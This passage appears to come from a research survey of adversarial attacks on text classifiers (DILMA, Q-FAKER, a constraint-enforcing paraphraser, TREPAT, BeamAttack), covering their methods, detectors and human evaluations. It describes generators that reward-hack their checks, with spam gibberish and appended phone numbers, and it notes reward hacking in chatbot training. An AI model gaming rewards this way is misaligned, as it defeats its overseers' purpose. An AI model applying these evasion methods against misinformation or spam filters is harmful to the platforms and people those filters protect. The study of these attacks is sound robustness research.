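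In the two DILMA rows, adding the distance term made the attack on AG News harder to detect but less effective. The AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.73, and the victim's accuracy fell by 9 points instead of 13. On the other datasets, the term made little difference to detection, and on SST-2 the attack did more damage with it.

The number of edits probably explains the result on AG News. Fursov and colleagues score each successful attack as one divided by its number of word edits, then average over all texts. Without the distance term, the attack scored 0.023 and lowered accuracy by 13 points, which implies an average of at least five edits per successful text. With the term, the average is about four. The AG News texts in this study averaged fewer than seven words, so both versions rewrote most of a typical text.

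The human evaluation of DILMA does not show whether people would notice its changes. Crowd workers labelled 200 SST-2 sentences altered by five attacks, with five workers per sentence. The majority gave the correct label for 70% of DILMA's sentences and 72% of HotFlip's. Since HotFlip had so little effect on the victim classifier, some of the errors may come from sentences that were hard to label before any attack. The paper does not report how often workers labelled the original sentences correctly, and the workers did not rate how natural the sentences sounded.

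### Q-FAKER: steering a text as it is written

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) also avoids querying the victim, under stricter conditions. The attacker knows the task, such as spam detection, but has neither the victim's outputs nor its training data. The attacker therefore trains a substitute classifier on a different dataset for the same task. The substitute is GPT-2 with one added layer of about 1,000 trainable parameters, and the same GPT-2 generates the adversarial text.

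Q-FAKER keeps the first half of the original and has GPT-2 continue it. Before each new token, the attack uses the substitute to compute how changing GPT-2's stored internal vectors would increase the classification error. It then shifts the vectors in that direction in ten small steps, and GPT-2 predicts the next token from the result. Unlike DILMA, Q-FAKER does not change the language model's weights. It adapts an earlier technique for steering generated text towards a chosen topic or tone.

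To protect fluency, Q-FAKER combines the steered probabilities $\tilde{p}$ with those of the unmodified model:

$$p_{\text{fusion}} \propto p_{\text{orig}}^{\,1-\lambda} \cdot \tilde{p}^{\,\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 0.97$$

At this setting, the unmodified model has very little influence. Suppose two tokens are equally likely after steering, but the unmodified model assigns the first a hundred times the probability of the second. The combination favours the first by a factor of only $100^{0.03}$, about 1.15. Any fluency must therefore come mainly from GPT-2 itself and the small size of the shifts.

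The formula also leaves out the second half of the original. GPT-2 continues the opening without seeing that half, so only the copied first half directly protects the meaning. When Na and colleagues copied less than half, the attack succeeded more often but similarity dropped sharply.

Q-FAKER succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets of sensitive company information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. Most competing attacks scored close to zero, partly because the comparison limited them to ten queries, and methods like TextFooler normally need far more.

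On one dataset of Amazon reviews, Q-FAKER's texts had an average perplexity of 26, against 194 for PWWS and 1,281 for BERT-Attack. Low perplexity is expected of text written by a language model. Q-FAKER's USE similarity was 0.75, lower than PWWS's 0.85 and BERT-Attack's 0.78. On three other datasets it was between 0.53 and 0.57, which is low for texts whose first halves are identical.

Four people rated 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. In the sensitive-information dataset, they labelled 84% of the originals and 82% of the altered texts correctly. They rated the altered texts 4.11 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.93 for the originals, and 3.84 for how well they kept the original meaning. In the spam dataset, the altered texts also scored higher for naturalness. Na and colleagues point out that many of the originals were informal and ungrammatical, which gave GPT-2 an advantage.

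In one published example, the original says that two people "were part of enrons office of the chairman", and the altered version says they "were part of the same enrons group". The altered version reads well enough but leaves out the office. If that detail made the original sensitive, a classifier is right not to flag the altered version.

### A detector that also missed TextFooler

In an appendix, Na and colleagues tested the word-removal detector on attacks against the Amazon reviews:

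| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 82.4 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| TextFooler | 58.5 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| CT-GAT | 57.8 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| Q-FAKER | 55.8 | 54.5 | 51.8 |

The CT-GAT attack trains its generator on other attacks' outputs. Each F1 score is lower than both the precision and the recall beside it, so the figures must be averages over the altered and ordinary classes. If the test set was balanced, guessing would score about 50, so the detector was almost useless against Q-FAKER.

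But the detector was almost useless against TextFooler too. Mosca and colleagues reported that it reached F1 scores of 94 to 96 against TextFooler on long film reviews, news items and Yelp reviews, without being trained on that attack. Something in the newer setup must have weakened it. Na and colleagues do not state what they trained it on, so readers cannot tell whether the training data included any of Q-FAKER's outputs. Q-FAKER's lead over TextFooler is only 3.2 points, which is weak evidence that it evades detection better.

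Retraining on Q-FAKER's texts might not help this detector, because it relies on a few words causing the wrong prediction, and Q-FAKER can spread the effect over half the text. Mosca and colleagues expected that defences like theirs could prompt attacks of this kind. A retrained detector that takes the text itself as input would have other clues, such as a change of style halfway through or statistical patterns typical of GPT-2. An informal message that suddenly becomes grammatical could seem more natural to a reader and still be easy for software to detect.

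The Q-FAKER paper does not measure how much avoiding detection lowers the attack's success rate. Its experiments vary the copied share and the steering strength but measure only success and similarity. The non-detectable attack success rate, proposed in *$DA^3$* (2023), would help because it counts only texts that fool the victim and also escape a detector. If an attack fools the victim on 60 of 100 texts and the detector catches 25 of those, the rate is 35%. Neither DILMA's nor Q-FAKER's published results include this rate. HotFlip's low AUC on AG News would barely raise its rate, because the attack lowered the victim's accuracy there by only one point.

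## A paraphrase model trained with a reward that enforces constraints

DILMA and Q-FAKER both compute new gradients for every text they attack. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a generator that can rewrite any new text without further optimisation. They started from a version of T5, a Google transformer that reads one text and writes another, that had already been trained to paraphrase. They then trained it to favour paraphrases that the victim classifier gets wrong. The attacker needs the classifier's probability for the true class, but not its gradients.

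The generator learns from a reward that falls to zero if a paraphrase fails any of five checks. An earlier attack that added its rewards together shows why this might be necessary.

### Weighted rewards in 2017 and 2026

In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) trained a generator to rewrite spam so that a simple word-counting filter would let it through. The reward was a weighted sum of the filter's probability for "not spam" and the rewrite's similarity to the original. As training went on, the generator produced strings of words that the filter associated with legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, such as "hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz". These were unrelated to the original message, but the filter's high score outweighed the low similarity. Wong calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

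When the reward weights filter score and similarity equally, gibberish can earn more than a faithful rewrite. Gibberish with a filter score of 0.99 and a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.595, while a faithful rewrite with a filter score of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.95 earns 0.5. All of Wong's training runs broke down into repetitive output within one to four passes through the data.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, still defined the reward as a weighted average of USE similarity and the drop in the victim's confidence. They saw no clear benefit from tuning the settings and ended up giving similarity a weight of zero, instead limiting the attack to three changed tokens per text. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like MNLI, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 2% with 13 queries per text, but the average USE similarity was only 0.65. One of its examples turns "those people."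 into "those peopleg". An untrained version of the attack had already lowered accuracy to 5.7%, so training contributed little.

### The reward and its five checks

Let $V(x, x')$ be the drop in the classifier's probability for the true class when the paraphrase $x'$ replaces the original $x$. With the settings that Roth and colleagues used, the reward is

$$r(x, x') = \max\Big(0,\ \min\big(10,\ 35\,\delta(x, x')\,V(x, x')\big)\Big),$$

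where $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check and 0 otherwise.

| What the check should protect | Condition |
|---|---|
| True label | A language model puts the probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original below 0.2 |
| Meaning | The cosine similarity of the sentence embeddings is at least 0.8 |
| Grammar | A language model puts the probability that the sentence is acceptable English at 0.5 or more |
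| Length | The paraphrase is within 30 characters of the original's length |
| No easy hedging | The paraphrase does not start or end with an added "however", "nonetheless" or similar phrase |

Suppose the classifier is 95% sure of the correct label. A paraphrase that lowers this to 85% gets a reward of 3.5. One that lowers it to 60% would get 12.25, but the reward is capped at 10. If that same paraphrase had a contradiction probability of 0.25, its reward would be 0.

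The reward reaches its cap of 10 when the classifier's confidence in the correct label drops by about 0.29. A paraphrase that lowers this confidence from 99% to 70% therefore earns the full reward, even though the classifier still gives the right label.

Three of the five checks are neural networks, and Roth and colleagues chose small ones to save time and memory. The grammar check is the same kind of model that gave word salad high acceptability scores in tests by Xu and colleagues.

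Starting from a working paraphraser largely avoids the risk that nearly all the generator's outputs earn zero reward. Even before training, the paraphraser found a paraphrase that passed every check and fooled the classifier for 11% to 31% of texts, depending on the dataset and how it generated candidates.

### REINFORCE, the baseline and the KL penalty

Instead of blending tokens to obtain gradients, as DILMA does, Roth and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that needs only the value of the reward:

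1. Draw a paraphrase from the generator.
2. Compute its reward and subtract a baseline.
3. Adjust the generator's weights to make that paraphrase more probable if the result is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

The full loss for one paraphrase is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(r(x, x') - b(x) - \beta D_{KL}\big)\,\log \pi(x' \mid x),$$

where $\pi(x' \mid x)$ is the generator's probability of writing $x'$.

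The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward of the last 48 paraphrases that the generator produced for the same original. It is usually used to make training more stable, but here it also makes a reward of zero count as a penalty. Without it, a paraphrase that failed a check would leave the weights unchanged. If the average is 6, a failed paraphrase counts as −6 and becomes less probable, while one with a reward of 10 counts as +4. But if all 48 rewards were zero, the baseline is zero, and another failure leaves the weights unchanged. The generator therefore learns mostly from texts that it can already attack.

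The last term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, holds the generator near its starting point. If $\rho$ is the original paraphraser, the penalty for one paraphrase is

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\big(\log \pi(x' \mid x) - \log \rho(x' \mid x)\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. It grows when the trained generator favours a text that the original paraphraser would rarely have written. Roth and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ to 0.4. If training has made each token ten times as probable, the penalty is 0.4 × 2.3, or about 0.9. That can decide between two paraphrases that both earn 10. It is far too small to make up for the difference between a paraphrase that earns 10 and an ordinary one that earns nothing.

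Chatbot developers often use the same penalty when they train on a learned reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without it, a model might exploit the reward's errors. It is unclear how much the penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar reward hacking at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave the penalty out.

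### Success with 48 paraphrases per text

Roth and colleagues attacked classifiers for short film reviews and for financial news sentences from Financial PhraseBank. The financial labels are positive, neutral or negative, according to the news's likely effect on a share price. The generator wrote 48 paraphrases of each text, and the attack succeeded if at least one passed all five checks and fooled the classifier. Beam search, which builds several of the most probable sentences in parallel, gave the highest success rates.

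| Attack on Financial PhraseBank | Success | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 11.3% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE | 60.4% | 76 |
| Strongest comparison attack | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Paraphraser after training | 88.1% | 48 |

All the attacks had to meet the same five constraints. The strongest comparison attack replaces, inserts and deletes words that a language model suggests, and keeps the five best versions at each step. Its lead over the trained paraphraser amounts to five of the 159 test texts. On film reviews, training raised success from 14.5% to 85.5%, while the strongest comparison attack reached 93.9% with 976 queries. (These figures come from the paper's tables. Its running text gives lower ones for beam search, 82.0% and 61.9%.)

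The results are from the best of three training runs, chosen on separate validation data, and the runs varied a lot. The count of 48 queries also excludes those used in training. In each pass through the 1,370 financial training texts, the generator writes one paraphrase per text to learn from and 48 more to update the baseline. If the attack queries the classifier about every paraphrase, each pass takes about 67,000 queries, and Roth and colleagues allowed up to 200 passes. With 67,000 queries, the strongest comparison attack could process about 50 texts. The trained paraphraser therefore saves queries only if the attacker has many texts to disguise, or has a copy of the classifier to train against.

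Some of the successful attacks are convincing. The classifier rates "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" as negative, but replacing "decreased" with "were limited" changes the label to neutral, even though an investor can still see that sales fell.

Other examples are harder to judge. In a further test, where the classifier predicts what type of answer a question needs, the generator turned "Where does one find Rider College?" into "How does one find Rider College?" The classifier's prediction changed from a location, which was correct, to an abbreviation. The new prediction is clearly wrong, but the new question may well be a request for directions, in which case the true label has changed too.

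### How often the true label survives

Roth and colleagues checked the labels by hand for 41 of the financial texts. Three of the paper's authors rated each example without knowing which attack had produced it. They decided by majority vote whether it had the same sentiment as the original from an investor's point of view. They judged the sentiment unchanged in 59% of the trained model's examples, 50% of those from the strongest comparison attack and all of those from the untrained paraphraser.

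All these examples had passed the same checks at the same thresholds. The untrained paraphraser had not been optimised against the classifier, and its paraphrases that fooled the classifier kept their true label. When training or a search selected for fooling the classifier, passing the checks was a much weaker guarantee that the label was preserved. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern. However, the untrained paraphraser had examples for only 18 of the 41 texts, and those may have been easier to paraphrase without changing the label.

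Multiplying the success rate by the share of labels kept gives a rough estimate of how often each attack produces a real adversarial example:

| Method | Success | Label kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser after training | 88.1% | 59% | about 52% |
| Strongest comparison attack | 91.2% | 50% | about 46% |
| Paraphraser before training | 11.3% | 100% | about 11% |

The adjustment puts the trained paraphraser slightly ahead of the strongest comparison attack, but that lead is unreliable because the 59% and the 88.1% come from different runs. For the human check, Roth and colleagues used a variant of beam search that produces more varied paraphrases, and the attack succeeded on only 79% to 80% of texts. Multiplying the 59% by that rate gives about 47%, almost the same as the comparison attack's 46%.

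The sample is also too small to show whether the two attacks differ. If the 41 texts were independent judgements, the margin of error on the 59% would be about 15 percentage points. The texts were not a random sample either. The untrained paraphraser had succeeded on 18 of them (44%), compared with at most 21% of the whole test set.

The product also combines two different units. The success rate is the share of texts for which at least one of 48 paraphrases worked, while label preservation is measured on individual examples. In the beam-search run, about 28 of the 48 paraphrases worked on average. Some of a text's working paraphrases can keep the label while others lose it, so an attacker who read through them could do better than 47%. An attacker who sent one of them at random could expect roughly 47%. The comparison attack returns only one example per text, so the attacker can't choose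 among several.

Label preservation rates are also hard to compare between papers. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports up to 93% for TextFooler on film reviews, whereas annotators for the single-word attack paper put it at 69%. Roth and colleagues attribute such differences to the instructions, the strictness of the raters and the choice of dataset. They did not ask their own raters whether the examples sounded natural or looked suspicious, so the study has no human evidence on how noticeable the changes are.

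### How the generator exploited the checks

During training, the generator found many ways to earn the reward without writing a good paraphrase. Roth and colleagues illustrate them with the negative film review "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The table adds the change in length, counted from their examples.

| Behaviour | Change to the review | Characters added or removed |
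|---|---|---|
| Very short sentence | Only "safe conduct." remains | −82 |
| Truncation | Stops after "well-intentioned" | −43 |
| Contradiction | "fails to hit" becomes "hit" | −9 |
| Contrast phrases | Adds "although" at the start and "nonetheless" at the end | +22 |
| Padding | Adds "and" six times at the end | +24 |
| Phone numbers | Adds "888-739-5110" twice at the end | +26 |

The original design included the first three checks. Roth and colleagues added the other two by trial and error. The length limit stops very short sentences, and the ban on contrast phrases stops the generator from softening every text with "nonetheless". They accepted the generator's other behaviours if the resulting texts passed the checks.

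The length limit rules out the truncation in the table, but the padding and the phone numbers fit within 30 characters. Unlike the contradiction, which reads well but reverses the verdict by turning "fails to hit" into "hit", these two behaviours leave the verdict unchanged. A classifier that changes its answer when a phone number is added to the end of a negative review has therefore made a real mistake. But any reader would notice the number, and none of the five checks measures that directly.

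Banning a phrase can also lead the generator to use a substitute. For a review that begins "suffers from unlikable characters", all eight of the published beam-search candidates end with "but there is something" or a cut-off version of it. This phrase has much the same effect as "nonetheless" but isn't on the list of banned phrases. Roth and colleagues observe that the generator learned phrases that shift the sentiment of many texts and inserted them repeatedly, which they consider less desirable than tailoring a paraphrase to each text. The repetition could also help a defender, who would only need to look for the repeated phrase.

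The financial examples point to a gap in the contradiction check, which can miss a change of sentiment that leaves the facts the same. One original sentence, which the dataset labels as negative, says that a company "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs". Several candidates say that the company will "see success in reducing" or "benefit from reducing" the jobs. These versions describe the same job cuts, so they don't contradict the original, but an investor could reasonably read them as good news.

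The similarity threshold is unlikely to catch such changes either. In one example from *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down", and the two sentences have a USE similarity of 0.93. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a similarity check on 56 instructions with altered meanings, including one in which "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug". The lowest similarity was 0.832, so a threshold of 0.8 would have let all 56 through.

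Frias also tried a model that detects contradictions. It separated altered from faithful instructions fairly well on one set of texts (AUC 0.83), but barely better than guessing on another (0.53). The sets were small and Frias used different models from Roth and colleagues, but the result casts doubt on whether adding a contradiction check to a similarity threshold solves the problem.

### Can the proxies still serve?

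Roth and colleagues accept that some of these behaviours are reward hacking, but reply that the checks are only proxies for human preferences and that the reward can still be effective as long as such behaviours remain limited. They went further in an earlier abstract of the work, *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022), where they said that the reward avoids many such failures.

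The defence has some merit. Even after adjusting for lost labels, the trained paraphraser produces a real adversarial example several times as often as the untrained one. The strongest comparison attack kept the label no more often, so training a generator is not obviously worse than searching for each text separately. But about two in five of the rated examples lost their label, which is more than "limited" suggests.

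One way to limit the damage is to stop training earlier. In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a similar generator by gradient descent and reported that longer training made the attack stronger and the text worse. They used a score that included text quality to decide when to stop. The constraint-enforcing attack uses only its success rate, which counts every text that gets past the checks.

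Another option is to keep adding checks as new tricks appear, as Roth and colleagues did by hand. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automated this for chatbots. A language model periodically reads the chatbot's responses during training and drafts penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage, and a second model applies them to every response. The habits spread to most responses when the penalties were left out. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and led to better results on outside benchmarks. For a text attack, the model that drafts the penalties would have to recognise what a reader finds odd, which is the same judgement that the original checks were meant to replace.

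## TREPAT: language-model rewrites judged by the BODEGA score

Roth and colleagues had to train their paraphraser against the victim classifier before using it in an attack. An attacker can skip that step by using a general-purpose language model, which rewrites text on request. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) take this approach in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. Their attack, TREPAT, targets misinformation classifiers and sends them at most 50 queries per text.

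TREPAT was evaluated on BODEGA, a benchmark that combines an attack's success and the rewrite's closeness to the original text in a single score. In a 2024 competition that used the same score, human judges ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to the score.

### A score that multiplies success by similarity

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA to compare attacks on four tasks in which a classifier decides whether a text is credible.

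| Task | What the classifier reads | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda recognition | A sentence from a news article | 24 words |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | 41 words |
| Rumour detection | A Twitter thread | 320 words |
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole news article | 709 words |

The TREPAT experiments use four victim classifiers per task: a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions), BERT, and versions of Google's Gemma language model with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

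The score for an altered text $x'$ is

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = d(x, x') \times \text{BLEURT}(x, x') \times c(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is 1 if the classifier's answer has changed and 0 if it has not. BLEURT, the model trained on ratings of translations, stands for meaning, and $c$ is the edit distance in characters, converted to a similarity between 0 and 1. An attack's score on a task is the average over all texts, including the failures.

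Most papers report a success rate under some limit on how much of the text may change, but Przybyła and colleagues saw no clear way to define such a limit across tasks. The BODEGA score avoids the limit by multiplying its components. A 10% drop in the BLEURT score therefore lowers the result as much as a 10% drop in character similarity, even though a reader who never sees the original has no reason to care about character similarity.

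Suppose one attack changes a single word, altering the sentence's meaning, and gets a BLEURT score of 0.75 and a character similarity of 0.97. Another rewrites the whole sentence faithfully and gets 0.90 and 0.50. If both fool the classifier, the one-word change scores 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.73, and the faithful rewrite scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. BLEURT correctly gives the faithful rewrite the higher score, but the difference in character similarity reverses the ranking. Even a perfect BLEURT score would only raise the faithful rewrite to 0.50.

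Two published attacks alter the sentence "sleipnir has eight legs", about the horse in Norse myth. BERT-Attack changes "eight" to "six", which takes four character edits. TREPAT changes "legs." to "hooves!", which takes six. TREPAT's version sounds odd but keeps the correct number.

The factor $d$ also counts cases where the classifier's new answer is correct, and how much this matters depends on the task. A hyperpartisan article's label comes from the outlet that published it, so swapping a word hardly affects the label, but in fact-checking, changing one word can turn a true claim into a false one.

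### The 2024 competition and its human judges

Six teams entered InCrediblAE, a research competition that used BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth on COVID-19 tweets. They attacked a BiLSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. The human evaluation, reported in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used 100 successful texts from each team's attack on the fact-checking RoBERTa. Annotators decided whether each text kept the original's meaning, changed it or made no sense.

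The table gives the automatic results for the same classifier and task. The last column is the share of changed answers multiplied by the share of texts that kept their meaning.

| Team | Main edits | Answer changed | BODEGA score | Meaning kept | Changed answer and kept meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Words | 100% | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Words | 100% | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
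| TurQUaz | Spaces and look-alike characters | 100% | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 100% | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Characters and words | 68% | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

The rank correlation between the BODEGA score and the share of meanings kept is −0.94, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. This is partly justified, because SINAI's careful edits failed to change the classifier's answer half the time, and the score should reflect that. But the last column also accounts for these failures, and the two teams with the highest BODEGA scores still rank lowest there.

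BLEURT is a large part of the problem. It gave TextTrojaners' successful texts an average of 0.84 and MMU_NLP's 0.78, although only 7% of TextTrojaners' texts kept their meaning, compared with 96% of MMU_NLP's. BLEURT treats a sentence with a changed year or place name as almost identical to the original, but it may treat a word containing a foreign character as a different word. Przybyła and colleagues found that OpenFact's texts often changed times and locations.

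The organisers picked fact-checking for this test because small edits change the meaning most there, so the word-based attacks would probably have kept more of the meaning in long news articles. The initial annotators also agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), and half of them came from the competing teams. Neither point is likely to explain a gap between 7% and 99%.

SINAI's 99% is easier to misread as evidence that its changes go unnoticed. The annotators were asked about meaning and saw both texts with the differences highlighted, although the organisers suggest that look-alike characters, such as a 1 in place of an l, can deceive the annotator's eye. A person can recognise a word with a strange letter and still suspect tampering. The organisers acknowledge elsewhere that readers may refuse to engage with text that looks distorted, an effect their evaluation did not measure.

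### BeamAttack: over 99% success and 7% kept meanings

A year later, TextTrojaners' entry, BeamAttack, became its own paper, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). The abstract reports a success rate of over 99% "while preserving the semantic and lexical similarity of the original texts", but the analysis section gives 97.16%. Against BERT on rumours, the rate was 80%.

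BeamAttack ranks the words by their influence on the classifier, then tries keeping each one, deleting it, or replacing it with a word predicted by a masked language model. At each step, beam search keeps the partly altered texts that have moved the classifier's probability furthest. Against the fact-checking RoBERTa, the search collects ten texts that change the classifier's answer and returns the one with the highest BLEURT score.

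BLEURT is therefore used only at the end, and it cannot preserve the meaning if all ten candidates have already lost it. Like GBDA's fluency penalty, the masked language model does little to preserve the original word's meaning. For example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The annotators classed 63% of BeamAttack's texts as changed in meaning and 30% as nonsense, and Fazla and colleagues suspect that the deletions caused much of the nonsense.

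Their analysis also shows that "facts" was used as a substitute in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, presumably because the search rewarded words that push the classifier towards one label or the other. The trained paraphraser used "but there is something" in the same way.

### How TREPAT builds a rewrite

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion cite the competition and the number of queries as their reasons for trying something other than word replacement. BeamAttack averaged about 4,300 queries per article against BERT on hyperpartisan news, and a platform would presumably block a user long before that. Social media sites do not publish their posting limits, but estimates range from 10 to 100 posts a day, so TREPAT is limited to 50 queries.

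The attack works as follows.

1. Split the text into sentences, and long sentences into phrases.
2. Ask a language model for five rephrasings of each fragment.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original fragment and break it down into separate small changes.
4. Apply the changes in different combinations, querying the classifier each time, until its answer changes.
5. If the changes run out, ask for new rephrasings of the best version so far.

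A small Gemma model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". Comparing the two sentences in step 3 yields three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". A method that swaps single words could not make the first two.

Three changes can be combined in only seven ways, but forty can be combined in over a trillion, so TREPAT uses beam search here too, keeping the five versions that have lowered the classifier's confidence most. It therefore needs the classifier's score, which a real user would rarely see, and not just its label. Przybyła and colleagues say they deliberately kept this requirement to avoid publishing a tool that attackers could use as it stands.

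TREPAT relies on the language model to supply changes that preserve meaning and fluency, and on the search to apply no more of them than necessary. The search itself measures neither meaning nor fluency. Two filters help by discarding changes that cover more than two-thirds of a fragment or a third of the whole text, and changes that only add or only delete words.

The researchers tried six prompts. Asking for a less formal style gave the highest BODEGA scores on news and encyclopaedia text, while asking for a more formal one worked best on tweets. The classifiers were therefore weakest when the rewrite departed from the source's usual style. BLEURT scores barely differed between the six prompts, so they would not reflect a reader's sense that a news article had become too chatty.

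### Why split the rewrites at all?

In preliminary tests, the language models' rephrasings were usually of little use unmodified. Smaller models dropped important parts of long sentences, and a typical rephrasing contained many changes when one or two would have fooled the classifier. The extra changes only made the text less similar to the original.

The main experiments had more mixed results. They include a simple version of TREPAT that submits each rephrasing whole. For BERT, the table shows the share of answers changed, followed by the BODEGA score. The comparison attack is the one with the highest BODEGA score among BERT-Attack, BeamAttack and a faster version of BERT-Attack that picks words at random.

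| Task | Best earlier attack | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, split into changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 34.6% / 0.231 | 56.3% / 0.156 | 38.7% / 0.231 |
| Fact-checking | 30.9% / 0.229 | 64.4% / 0.378 | 44.4% / 0.335 |
| Rumours | 3.6% / 0.031 | 17.1% / 0.099 | 14.2% / 0.118 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 11.0% / 0.073 | 30.0% / 0.265 | 18.5% / 0.172 |

Whole rephrasings changed BERT's prediction more often on every task and still had the higher BODEGA score on two. They did worst on propaganda, where the text is a single sentence and a rephrased fragment can make up most of it. Character similarity fell to 0.46 on that task. In a 709-word article, a rephrased fragment leaves nearly all the text unchanged, and character similarity stayed at 0.98.

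The result on propaganda depends on the character factor. Without it, whole rephrasings would score about 0.30 and split ones about 0.28. These figures are only approximate, since they multiply the average success by the average BLEURT score. The whole rephrasings still had a poor average BLEURT score of 0.54, against 0.71 for the split version. But a benchmark that penalises rewording itself will favour splitting on short texts.

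Across all four victims, one of the two TREPAT versions had the highest score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier. Much of this lead comes from the 50-query limit. BERT-Attack begins by removing each word in turn, as TextFooler does, so on a long article it uses up its queries before changing anything. It scored zero on hyperpartisan news against every victim. The paper also tests other limits, and BeamAttack gains an advantage once attackers have 250 queries.

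Larger classifiers were not consistently safer. The split version changed the answers of both Gemma models less often than BERT's on fact-checking and hyperpartisan news, but more often on propaganda and rumours.

### What the linguists preferred

Because automatic measures had done so badly in the competition, Przybyła and colleagues also had two linguists compare TREPAT's texts with those of the best earlier attack for the same victim and task. They compared 350 cases, a random fifth of those where both attacks had succeeded. For each case, a linguist saw the original and the two altered versions, in random order and with the changes marked, and chose which version kept the meaning better and which sounded more natural. The table gives TREPAT's share of these choices, excluding answers of "both" and "neither".

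| Task | Cases | Better meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 44 | 75.0% | 59.4% |

Weighted by the number of cases, TREPAT won about 66% of the comparisons on meaning and 50% on naturalness. So the language model helped with meaning but, overall, didn't make the text sound more natural, which is surprising because all of TREPAT's changes come from a model that writes fluently. In the cases that both linguists had decided, they agreed on meaning 75% of the time but on naturalness only 63%. Guessing would give about 50%, so small differences in naturalness mean little.

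The propaganda results can also be used to check the BODEGA score against human judgement. TREPAT and BERT-Attack tied at 0.231 when attacking BERT, and BERT-Attack had a slightly higher BLEURT score. The linguists, who judged texts from attacks on all four victim models, clearly preferred TREPAT for preserving meaning on the propaganda task.

Fact-checking is the task where TREPAT lost on naturalness, and the examples suggest why. BERT-Attack changes "american 1986 film" to "american 1987 film", which reads naturally but gets the date wrong. TREPAT keeps the correct date but writes the clumsy "american 1986 american movie". Przybyła and colleagues attribute such repetitions to the language model's tendency to hallucinate. Splitting a rephrasing into separate changes may also cause them. If the rephrasing moved "american" later in the sentence, the search would repeat the word by adding it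 in the new place without deleting it from the old one.

Elsewhere the language model did better, rewriting "They know nothing at all about catholicism" as "they don't have a clue about catholicism", while BERT-Attack produced the ungrammatical "they knows nothing". The models were less useful on crude or offensive material, which often accompanies misinformation. They tended to substitute euphemisms that strayed too far from the original, and the filters removed most of these.

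These judgements are relative, and the competition had already shown that word-replacement attacks often lose the original meaning. TREPAT won two-thirds of the comparisons against them, but this does not establish how many of its own texts kept the meaning. The naturalness question came close to measuring suspiciousness, since the guidelines told the linguists to mark down text that seemed manipulated or fake. But both linguists knew that every text had been altered and could see where.

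### Attacks that let a language model judge the meaning

Newer attacks often use language models to check similarity as well as to rewrite the text. In *From Insight to Exploit* (November 2025), one model rewrites the text and another scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. An attempt succeeds if the victim's output changes and the similarity score is at least 6 or 7, depending on the model. The attacker gets up to eight rounds of feedback. The more elaborate of the paper's two versions adds models that explain why the victim flagged the text and write new instructions for the attacker.

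The language-model judge handles some cases that older metrics get wrong. For two sentences that call a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", BERTScore gave 0.96, while the language model gave 1 out of 10. The elaborate version succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts when GPT-4o was both attacker and victim, and perplexity filters missed almost all of the results.

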